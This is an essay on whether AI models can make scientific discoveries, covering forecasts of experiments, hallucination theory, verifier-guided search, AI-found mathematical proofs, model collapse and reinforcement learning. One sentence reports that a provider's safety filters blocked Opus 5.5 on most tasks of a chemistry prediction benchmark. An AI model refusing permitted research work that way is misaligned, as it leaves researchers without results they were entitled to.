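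*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation. The correlation was low for field experiments, which observe people in ordinary life, and for differences in an effect between groups such as men and women. The version of the study published in 2026 also reports that GPT-4's predicted effects were systematically too large.

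Other results in this field are similar. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. These experiments came from well-known economics papers, so it is harder to rule out that the model had read about the results.

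The results of machine learning research looked much less predictable at first. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would work better, even when they could retrieve relevant papers.

Newer models do better on a related task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) started from working programs for eight past data-science competitions. Three models proposed changes to these programs, half meant to improve the score and half meant to worsen it. The researchers ran the changed programs and got 269 new results. Five models had to predict each new score from the original program, its score and the proposed change.

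Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the outcomes, while Kimi K3 had the lowest R², at 0.13. Every model underestimated large changes, the opposite of GPT-4's error in social science. Accuracy also depended on the problem. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. The experiments were new, so their results could not have been in the training data. But people have discussed the competitions at length online, so the training data probably included a good deal about what works in them.

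Laboratory science seems harder. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rank experiments by their measured outcomes. One task listed 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differed only in one additive, and the agent had to order them by how much product they yielded. Agents could search the web and run calculations for up to eight hours. A perfect ranking scored 1, and random rankings averaged 0.

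The researchers built 100 tasks from recent papers, hid the papers' identities and required agents to stop if they came across the source. Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 0.478, but its provider's safety filters blocked it so often that it had scores for only 44 tasks. Among agents with scores for all 100 tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 0.431. The median run across all the agents put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers selected tasks partly for difficulty, so these scores don't measure how predictable laboratory results are in general.

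The researchers took another 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, without using model scores to choose them. Twelve of the thirteen agents did significantly better than chance on these, but their success varied greatly even for the same materials. Every agent scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they can withstand. It seems the agents could work out the first ranking almost entirely from the record, but found little or nothing there that helped with the second.

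Astra typically worked 4.8 times as long at its highest effort setting as at its medium setting, but did not score higher. The agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Tu and colleagues attribute this to shared rules of thumb, such as assuming that an outcome always rises or falls with some property. Combining several models' forecasts would not remove an error they all share.

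### Why rare facts lead to false statements

When a model predicts something that is not in its training text, the prediction may be true or false. Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a model a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out how often a model that predicts text well can be expected to hallucinate, even if everything in its training text is true.

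Some facts don't follow from any rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose each training document states one such fact. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next document from the same source will state a fact that is not in the training documents. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a simple approximation. It is the number of *monofacts*, facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by the number of documents.

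For example, suppose ten documents each state one fact. One fact appears three times, two appear twice each, and three appear once each. Three of the ten documents state a fact that appears in no other document, so the monofact rate is 3/10, and it is reasonable to expect about three in ten further documents to state a fact that is not in the first ten.

The argument also depends on *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to language models by grouping the pieces of information that a model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, on average, the information in each group is as common in natural text as in the model's output.

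A calibrated model therefore has to give unseen facts about as much probability as they have in natural text. In the example, about 30% of its output should be statements it has never seen. Yet it has no way of knowing which unseen statements are true. Kalai and Vempala assume that all of them are equally likely to be true and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones, since there are far more lunches that a person might have had than lunches they did have. Almost all of that 30% will then be false. In symbols,

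hallucination rate ≥ M − C − ε,

where M is the monofact rate, C is the calibration error and ε is a correction that is small when the training set is large and true statements are rare.

This result doesn't cover every kind of mistake. There is no statistical reason for a model to get 572 < 120,523 wrong, because it can learn the rule. There is also no statistical reason for it to invent titles of published articles, since real titles usually appear many times in the training data, although models have often invented them. The result also doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because developers can train a model to be less calibrated. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns did this by shifting probability towards facts the model had learned well, and the model hallucinated less.

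### The frontier of possible truths

A discovery must also be a statement absent from the training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that a model would almost never make a discovery under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and true ones are exponentially rare, no method of choosing among them can do much better than chance.

In science, existing evidence makes some unseen statements much more plausible than others, which isn't the case for a list of strangers' lunches. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide possible statements into three groups. The first contains what the model has observed and whatever those observations settle. The second, called the frontier, contains statements that the data supports but doesn't settle. Given the data, each has a probability of being true between a lower limit α and an upper limit β. The third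 contains everything else. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions still apply there, and almost any statement a model produces from this group is false.

The theory gives a maximum and a minimum for D, the share of a model's output that should consist of discoveries on average:

α(1 − ρ)(M − C − ε₂) ≤ D ≤ β(M + C + ε₁).

M and C are again the monofact rate and calibration error. The new quantity ρ is the share of the model's unseen output that is outside the frontier, among the arbitrary statements. Each bound holds with probability 1 − δ for a chosen small number δ. The correction ε₁ is √(3 ln(3/δ)/N) for N training documents, which is about 0.0035 with a million documents and δ = 0.05. The correction ε₂ is √(6 ln(6/δ)/N) plus a term that becomes negligible when truths outside the frontier are rare enough.

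For the upper bound, a calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much probability as the missing mass, which the monofact rate estimates. Its frontier output therefore can't be much larger than M, and on average at most a fraction β of that output is true. The bound also requires that the model never groups a frontier statement with an observed one, since probability that belongs to known facts could then move to the frontier. The lower bound comes from subtracting the share of unseen output that falls outside the frontier and assuming that only a fraction α of the rest is true.

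If the monofact rate is 0.2 and the most probable frontier candidate has a 0.5 chance of being true, discoveries can make up at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the output, ignoring the error terms. If the least probable candidate also has a 0.1 chance and half of the unseen output misses the frontier, discoveries make up at least 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1%.

The theory also gives the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods within the frontier. If a fraction γ of the frontier statements a model produces is true, the ratio is γ/(1 − γ). When a quarter are true, this is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, or three falsehoods per discovery. A model could improve the ratio by producing only statements that are almost certain to be true, but these would add little to what people already know.

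Kalai and Vempala showed that facts seen only once lead a calibrated model to produce falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues reverse the usual reading of this result by showing that the same facts indicate how much room there is for discoveries. If every fact in a body of text appears many times, there is probably little left to learn from its source, but if many facts appear only once, much is probably still missing.

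Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, so the formula can't yet predict how many discoveries a real model will make. The theory also uses an unusual definition of truth, in which a statement is true only if the source of the documents has some chance of producing it. A truth that nobody would ever write down therefore counts as false. This makes the theory best suited to findings that people were likely to reach and publish anyway.

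### Testing the theory on materials and DNA

The researchers tested the main prediction, that more monofacts lead to more discoveries, with two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and the positions of the atoms in a crystal, and had to name the exact formula without being told which atom was which. Training examples came from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials. The test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Both dates are later than the models' knowledge cutoffs.

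In the DNA task, the model received a sequence of 200 bases (the chemical letters of DNA) and a desired change in the sequence's activity in three types of human cell. It had to find the single edit that had produced this change in an experiment. The experimental data also became public after both models' cutoffs, and the researchers held back a random portion of it for testing.

They built training sets of equal size in which the monofact rate rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In the materials task, they counted an example as a monofact if its combination of elements appeared only once in the set. In the DNA task, they counted a sequence as a monofact if no other sequence overlapped with it by more than 150 bases. These definitions are looser than the one in the theory, which applies to exact statements. For example, water and hydrogen peroxide are different compounds but have the same combination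 of elements.

Discoveries increased with the monofact rate in both tasks and both models, whether a model made one attempt or 16. In one materials test, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula within 16 attempts for 21.3% of the new materials when the training set had no monofacts and for 27.8% when it had only monofacts. The effect is modest, since most of the successes did not depend on monofacts. When the researchers withheld the crystal's structure, the success rate was lower but rose by a similar amount, from 13.9% to 20.6%.

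For held-out materials from the same 2024 database, discoveries and falsehoods both increased with the monofact rate, as the theory predicts. For the 2025 materials, 98% to 99% of the output was new to the model at every rate, so that share couldn't increase much. Instead, a higher rate replaced some falsehoods with discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that the later materials contained a different mix of elements, whereas the theory covers only new cases from the same source as the training data. The increase in discoveries among later materials is the more useful result for science, but it isn't a direct test of the theory.

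As expected, the effect of monofacts on discoveries depended on calibration. With three or five passes through the same training set, the model's calibration error grew with the monofact rate, and extra monofacts no longer led to more discoveries.

They also tested whether monofacts helped only because they made the training set more varied. They kept 10,000 examples and 5,000 combinations of elements throughout, and discoveries still increased as the monofact rate rose from 0 to 0.4. This rules out the simplest version of that explanation, but the spread of examples across combinations also changed. At a rate of 0, every combination had two examples. At 0.4, there was one example for each of 4,000 combinations and six for each of the other 1,000. The model may have learned from those sets of six how formulas vary when the elements stay the same.

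The benefit did not carry over from one science to another. Models trained only on the DNA task did far worse at finding materials, and their monofact rate made no difference. When training also included materials data, rare DNA examples generally helped, though not at every step. Training on many rare facts therefore doesn't give a model a general ability to discover things.

Counting only exact matches may miss some discoveries, because a model gets no credit for a different formula with the desired properties. But a match shows only that the formula is in the database. In the main test, the model also had the atomic positions of the material it was looking for, a considerable hint that a scientist searching for an unknown material would not have.

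### Telling discoveries from falsehoods

Suppose exactly one of four frontier candidates is true, and the data supports them equally. A perfect reasoner would give each a probability of 25%, which is calibrated but doesn't identify the true one. Identifying it takes two bits of information that the data does not contain. Asking the model again, or asking another model trained on the same text, would not supply them.

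Real models aren't perfect reasoners, so further thought can help. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-20b found more of the new materials. Kalai and Vempala also cite research showing that a model's probabilities, or its answers to follow-up questions, can expose some hallucinations. These methods work when the model already has information that bears on the statement, but they can't distinguish between candidates that its information supports equally.

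A model's predictions could still be useful if its confidence indicated which ones were reliable. On BrainBench, models were more often right when they were more confident. *SciPredict* (2026) reports no such relationship on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, where models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their confidence. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable. The final stage of training may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI found that reinforcement learning made GPT-4 less calibrated on a multiple-choice test.

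The missing information has to come from a further check. A verifier can do this when the answer follows from rules, but most claims about the world need a measurement, which is why researchers test the drug candidates proposed by systems that read the literature. The materials experiment gives some idea of how much checking this could involve. When gpt-oss-20b was given only the elements to use, its 16 attempts produced 13.7 different formulas on average, and the right one was among them for 13.9% of the materials, which works out to nearly 100 candidates for every match. Uzunoglu and colleagues could identify the matches because the answers were already in a database.

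## New results from proof and search, without new observations

A computer can check a hundred candidate proofs, but finding which of a hundred candidate materials works may require making and measuring them. Mathematics, games and programming are therefore the best places to see how far a system can get without new observations.

### What processing a text cannot add

Information theory limits how much any computation can reveal about the world. Let W be some fact about the world, X a text that depends on it, and Y anything computed from the text. The *data processing inequality* is then

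I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X).

The mutual information I(W;X) is the average number of bits by which reading X reduces a reader's uncertainty about W. It equals H(W) − H(W|X), where H(W) is the uncertainty before reading X and H(W|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. I(W;Y) is the same quantity for a reader who sees only Y.

For example, suppose W is the result of a fair coin toss and X is a note from a witness who reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about W and still has about 0.47 bits after reading the note, so the note carries about 0.53 bits of information about W, and no summary, translation or analysis of the note can carry more.

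The proof counts the information that X and Y jointly carry about W in two ways:

I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y).

The term I(W;Y|X) is the information Y adds about W for someone who already has X. It is zero because Y was computed from X alone. The last term can't be negative, so I(W;Y) can't exceed I(W;X). This still holds if the computation uses randomness, as long as the randomness doesn't depend on W.

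For a text-trained model, X is its training text and the prompt, and Y is its output. Longer reasoning can't give the output more information about the world than X contains. The inequality no longer applies if W can affect Y by another route, such as a measurement.

But the inequality does not account for effort. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so finding them adds zero bits, yet most people who see the number do not know them. In 2020, researchers factored a much larger number, the 250-digit RSA-250, with a calculation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Anyone can check their answer with one multiplication.

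### What a limited reasoner gains from deduction

If the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion, it is unclear how anyone can learn something from deduction. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this problem the "scandal of deduction" and proposed an answer around 1970.

Hintikka described possible worlds by the kinds of individuals in them and the relations between those individuals, considering only a few individuals at a time. Some of these descriptions look possible but contain contradictions that appear only when someone considers more individuals together. Hintikka's depth information counts only the consistent possibilities that a statement rules out, and deduction never increases it. His surface information also counts the descriptions that only look consistent. Deduction can increase it by exposing a hidden contradiction, which leaves fewer apparent possibilities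 to consider.

Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009) that Hintikka's measure assigns zero information to every inference in propositional logic, which uses only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". Some of these inferences are far too long for anyone to carry out. Factoring a number of a given length can be written as a problem in propositional logic, so Hintikka's measure doesn't account for what we learn by factoring it.

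*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) examines whether applying a fixed transformation to existing data can create new and useful information. Classical information theory is little help here, partly because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The paper instead makes information depend on how much computing the learner can do.

The new measure starts from all the programs that can predict the data within a time limit. It selects the program P that minimizes

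|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the program has made its predictions. The length of the selected program is the data's *epiplexity*, a measure of the structure that a limited learner can extract. The remaining bits are time-bounded entropy, which looks like noise to that learner.

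A pseudorandom generator turns a short secret number into a long string of digits. A learner that can't reverse the process in the time available sees almost pure noise, so the string has high time-bounded entropy and very little epiplexity. Records of expert chess games have much more epiplexity. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that predicts expert moves quickly has to contain a great deal about openings, threats and endgames. A long computation from simple rules can therefore produce data that a limited learner can learn a lot from.

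This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the learner gains knowledge only of chess and not of, say, the weather. The paper also reports that practical estimates of epiplexity track trained systems' performance on later tasks, which suggests that the measure could help developers choose training data.

### Variation, evaluation and selective retention

The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that Sutton describes discovery as a process of variation, evaluation and selective retention. A system generates different options, tests them and keeps using the ones that work. Sutton, who co-wrote the essay on learning from experience, finds this process in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and reinforcement learning.

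Sutton thinks that plain generative models produce variation but cannot evaluate it. When their output is good, the quality usually comes from the texts or images they learned from. When it is truly novel, they have no way to judge it. He illustrates this with an old joke about research whose good parts are not novel and whose novel parts are not good. He says that a new idea "flickers away and is lost" if nobody recognizes its value.

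Sutton's criticism applies to models that don't evaluate their own output as they run. He accepts that people can evaluate it, for instance by picking the best of several generated images, and that it can also be checked against a clear goal such as checkmate or a valid proof. He says that systems with such evaluation added, including AlphaZero, AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code, are "capable of true creativity and true discovery".

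He also lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The example is awkward because AlphaFold learned from shapes that laboratories had already measured, and its new predictions have no comparable test until somebody measures the protein. The charge is also a little too strong. Language models were more often right on BrainBench when they were more confident, so a model without a verifier can sometimes sort its better guesses from its worse ones, though it still lacks a check that doesn't share its errors.

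### Search with a verifier

Systems that search with a verifier repeatedly propose candidates, check them, keep those that pass, and use them to make better proposals.

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, starting from random play. Its network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability *p*, along with an estimate *v* of the game's outcome. Before each move, the system searches several hundred possible continuations. It mostly explores moves that have a high *p* or have led to good positions, but it also explores some it has rarely tried. The share of the search that goes to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's original set.

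AlphaZero then plays the game against itself to the end, and the rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty that keeps its numbers from growing too large. The network thus learns to predict the winner and to guess immediately which moves the search took longer to find. The next search starts from these better guesses and can find better moves still. Silver and his co-authors reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018) that the system overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized processors.

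AlphaProof applies the same idea to Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each move is an instruction that changes what remains to be proved. Lean rejects invalid instructions and returns the remaining goals after valid ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain. DeepMind needed many more formal problems than people had written, so it used a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can practice proving or disproving.

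When a problem is especially hard, AlphaProof generates variations of it and continues training on them, sometimes for days. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. Another DeepMind system solved a fourth, which brought their combined score to the silver-medal standard.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores the result. A database keeps programs that score well or differ usefully from the others, and some of these go into the model's next prompt. The model's weights can stay fixed throughout, in which case the system improves through the programs it stores.

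AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, from Volker Strassen's work in 1969, needed 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

In the data processing inequality, the fixed rules behind each verifier are part of X, and every game or proof is part of Y, so the search adds no facts about the outside world.

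AlphaEvolve searched for better rules for scheduling jobs in Google's data centers. It scored each proposed rule in a simulator built from records of past workloads, so the search could use only the information in those records. Google gained new information when it put the chosen rule into use and found that it recovered an average of about 0.7% of computing capacity.

### From Erdős's list to the Jacobian conjecture

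The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems from the list. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed.

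These searches were useful, but they produced no new mathematics. A proof checker wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because a proof can be valid and already published. Someone has to search the published record to find out whether a result is new.

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. For nearly 80 years, mathematicians believed that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reports that in May OpenAI announced a counterexample from an internal model.

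In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had obtained from Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches or folds the space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A map that sends two different points to the same place can't be undone, so a counterexample needs a constant non-zero determinant and two such points.

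Alpöge's map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can confirm by hand that (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). A longer but routine calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. NDTV reports that Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman were among the mathematicians who confirmed the result.

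The formula was very hard to find but is easy to check, like a pair of prime factors. Attempted proofs of the conjecture had been much harder to check. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that eminent mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, published proofs with subtle errors. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture remains open.

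### Proofs that nobody has fully read

The best-known results from later in 2026 are far too long to check by hand. Two of them concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are distributed. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the actual count is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. How far the count can be from the estimate depends on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so no amount of checking could prove the hypothesis.

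On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. A Lean proof can still mislead people. For instance, its formal statement might not match the real Riemann hypothesis, or the proof might rely on a bug in the checking program.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026), a joint statement by the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, addressed these possibilities a day later. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that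 standard set theory is sound.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes independent checks at the University of Waterloo, which found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also checked a version of about 76,000 lines that Anthropic researchers and Claude produced within five days of the original, and it passed too. These checks make it very unlikely that the proof is wrong.

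OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, has had less outside checking. The prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time (a blowup). *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published in September 2026, presents a proof that it can, along with a Lean version. The proof applies to a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force, which the Clay prize rules allow.

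The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model all six Millennium problems still open. Up to 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. But in early December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, still said people were less certain of this proof than of the one for the Riemann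 hypothesis.

Real water never moves infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean that the equations no longer fully described it. The theorem is a result about the equations, and only measurements can show how real fluids behave when the equations fail.

There is also a dispute about what the model had to work from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent nearly a year on related problems with Alpöge, and they had kept drafts in Codex, an OpenAI programming tool. Buckmaster asked whether the model had learned from those drafts. The Pioneer reported that OpenAI at first couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI later said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. The answer affects how much of the proof can be credited to the model's own search, but not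 whether the proof is valid.

In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of the results, so the model doesn't always need a huge team of agents to find new ones. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs. Experts need to read the others before they can be counted as established.

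Two results from November had even less confirmation. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force, but they had not released the numerical data file needed to check a key step. The company Axiom Math announced an extension of the Riemann proof to a wider family of functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Axiom's Lean code compiles but assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that the code states them correctly.

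Even a proof that is certainly correct may teach people very little at first. According to the Bulgarian article *AI реши задача на 90 години*, Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his research, said that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript was not written for people and had not taught them much so far. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof is already 265 pages long, yet it depends on thirteen intermediate claims that it does not prove outright. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute said that the path to rigorous human understanding would "undoubtedly be arduous".

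Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, compared the Riemann proof to a volume in a library that holds every possible book. In his view, Alpöge had found the right volume and taken it off the shelf, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports. Such a library contains every true proof but many more false ones, so it is useless without a verifier to tell them apart.

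### Training on unchecked output

A model that trains on its own unchecked output can get worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

For example, someone might draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. Rare values are often missing from a sample, and the next curve then makes them rarer. With the usual formula for fitting the spread, the variance shrinks by 1% per round on average. After 100 rounds, it averages about 37% of its original value. The data processing inequality applies here because each round gets information about the original source only through the previous round's output.

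Shumailov's team found a similar decline in a small language model when each generation trained on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently colored tails. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They tested two methods, replacing the old data in each round and adding new data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while adding to it kept the error within about 1.64 times its initial value. Experiments with language models and image models gave similar results.

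This answers the prediction of inevitable collapse, but a model that merely avoids getting worse isn't discovering anything. Another reply, *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), by Yunzhen Feng and colleagues, is more relevant to discovery. It found that selecting generated examples with a verifier could prevent the decline and sometimes improve the model, even when the verifier made mistakes. AlphaZero, an extreme example, trained entirely on its own games and kept getting stronger because the rules of chess determined the result of every game.

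### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Developers now use reinforcement learning with a verifier to train language models on problems with checkable answers. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at things they could already do.

The dispute turns on a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers make *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

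pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of *k* attempts contains only failures. The researchers then average the result over all the problems.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves one in 50% of its attempts and the other in 1%. After training, it solves the easier problem 95% of the time and never solves the harder one. Its average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts, however, the original model almost certainly solves the easier problem and has a 92% chance of solving the harder one, so its average is about 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

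In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and co-authors compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning tests. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The original models also assigned fairly high probability to the reasoning that the trained models produced. Yue's team concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to find solutions they could already reach. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

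A high pass@k score can come partly from lucky guesses, especially when the answer is a small whole number. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. On this measure, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept an advantage on some mathematics tests even with many attempts. Guessing explains the programming results less convincingly, since a program is unlikely to pass a good set of tests by luck.

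Others think that Yue's team tested models whose training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, with measures to keep its answers varied. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. Where the original was already good, longer training sometimes narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, as Yue's team had found.

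Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested for a new ability more directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They first taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, each with a meaningless name, so its earlier training text couldn't have contained examples of them. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations then improved the model's performance on longer combinations too. Neither practice on single operations nor training the model to imitate its own correct answers had this effect. The model had learned a general way to combine operations it already knew.

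These findings are compatible. The training can only reinforce successes that occur, so a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from attempting it. But practice on easier problems can make a solution to a harder one likely enough to appear, and training can then reinforce that solution. AlphaZero progressed from random moves to expert chess in a similar way.

Some of the disagreement is also about what "ability" means. A language model usually gives every possible string of text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. But if its chance of success is one in a trillion, finding the proof would take too many attempts to be practical. Training that raises the chance to one in a hundred makes the proof practical to find, even though it adds no information about the world.

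## What a fixed record cannot settle

More reasoning can reveal what a record implies, but it can't show which of two explanations is correct if both fit the record equally well. For example, suppose a logbook contains thousands of entries about a switch and a lamp, with both on in half the entries and both off in the other half. The switch may control the lamp, or a hidden timer may control both.

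Bayes' rule gives the effect of the entries on the odds between these explanations:

new odds = old odds × P(entries | switch drives lamp) / P(entries | timer drives both).

Under either explanation, an entry has a 1/2 chance of being "both on" and a 1/2 chance of being "both off". The fraction is therefore exactly 1, and even a million more entries would not change the odds.

Now suppose someone forces the switch on at five randomly chosen times. If the switch drives the lamp, the lamp will be lit every time. If the timer drives both, the lamp will still be lit only half the time. The probability of finding it lit all five times is 1 if the switch drives it and (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 if the timer does, so that result multiplies the odds in favor of the switch by 32. Finding the lamp dark even once would rule out the switch explanation.

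A question is *identifiable* from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would settle it. The cause of the lamp's behavior is identifiable from trials in which someone forces the switch, but not from the logbook. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026), a position paper on AI for research, applies this idea to stalled research. If two mechanisms produce the same measurements, researchers may need a different measurement rather than more samples or hypotheses. With the lamp, someone could open the wall and find the timer, which is still observation, but of something the logbook left out.

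### Seeing, doing and imagining

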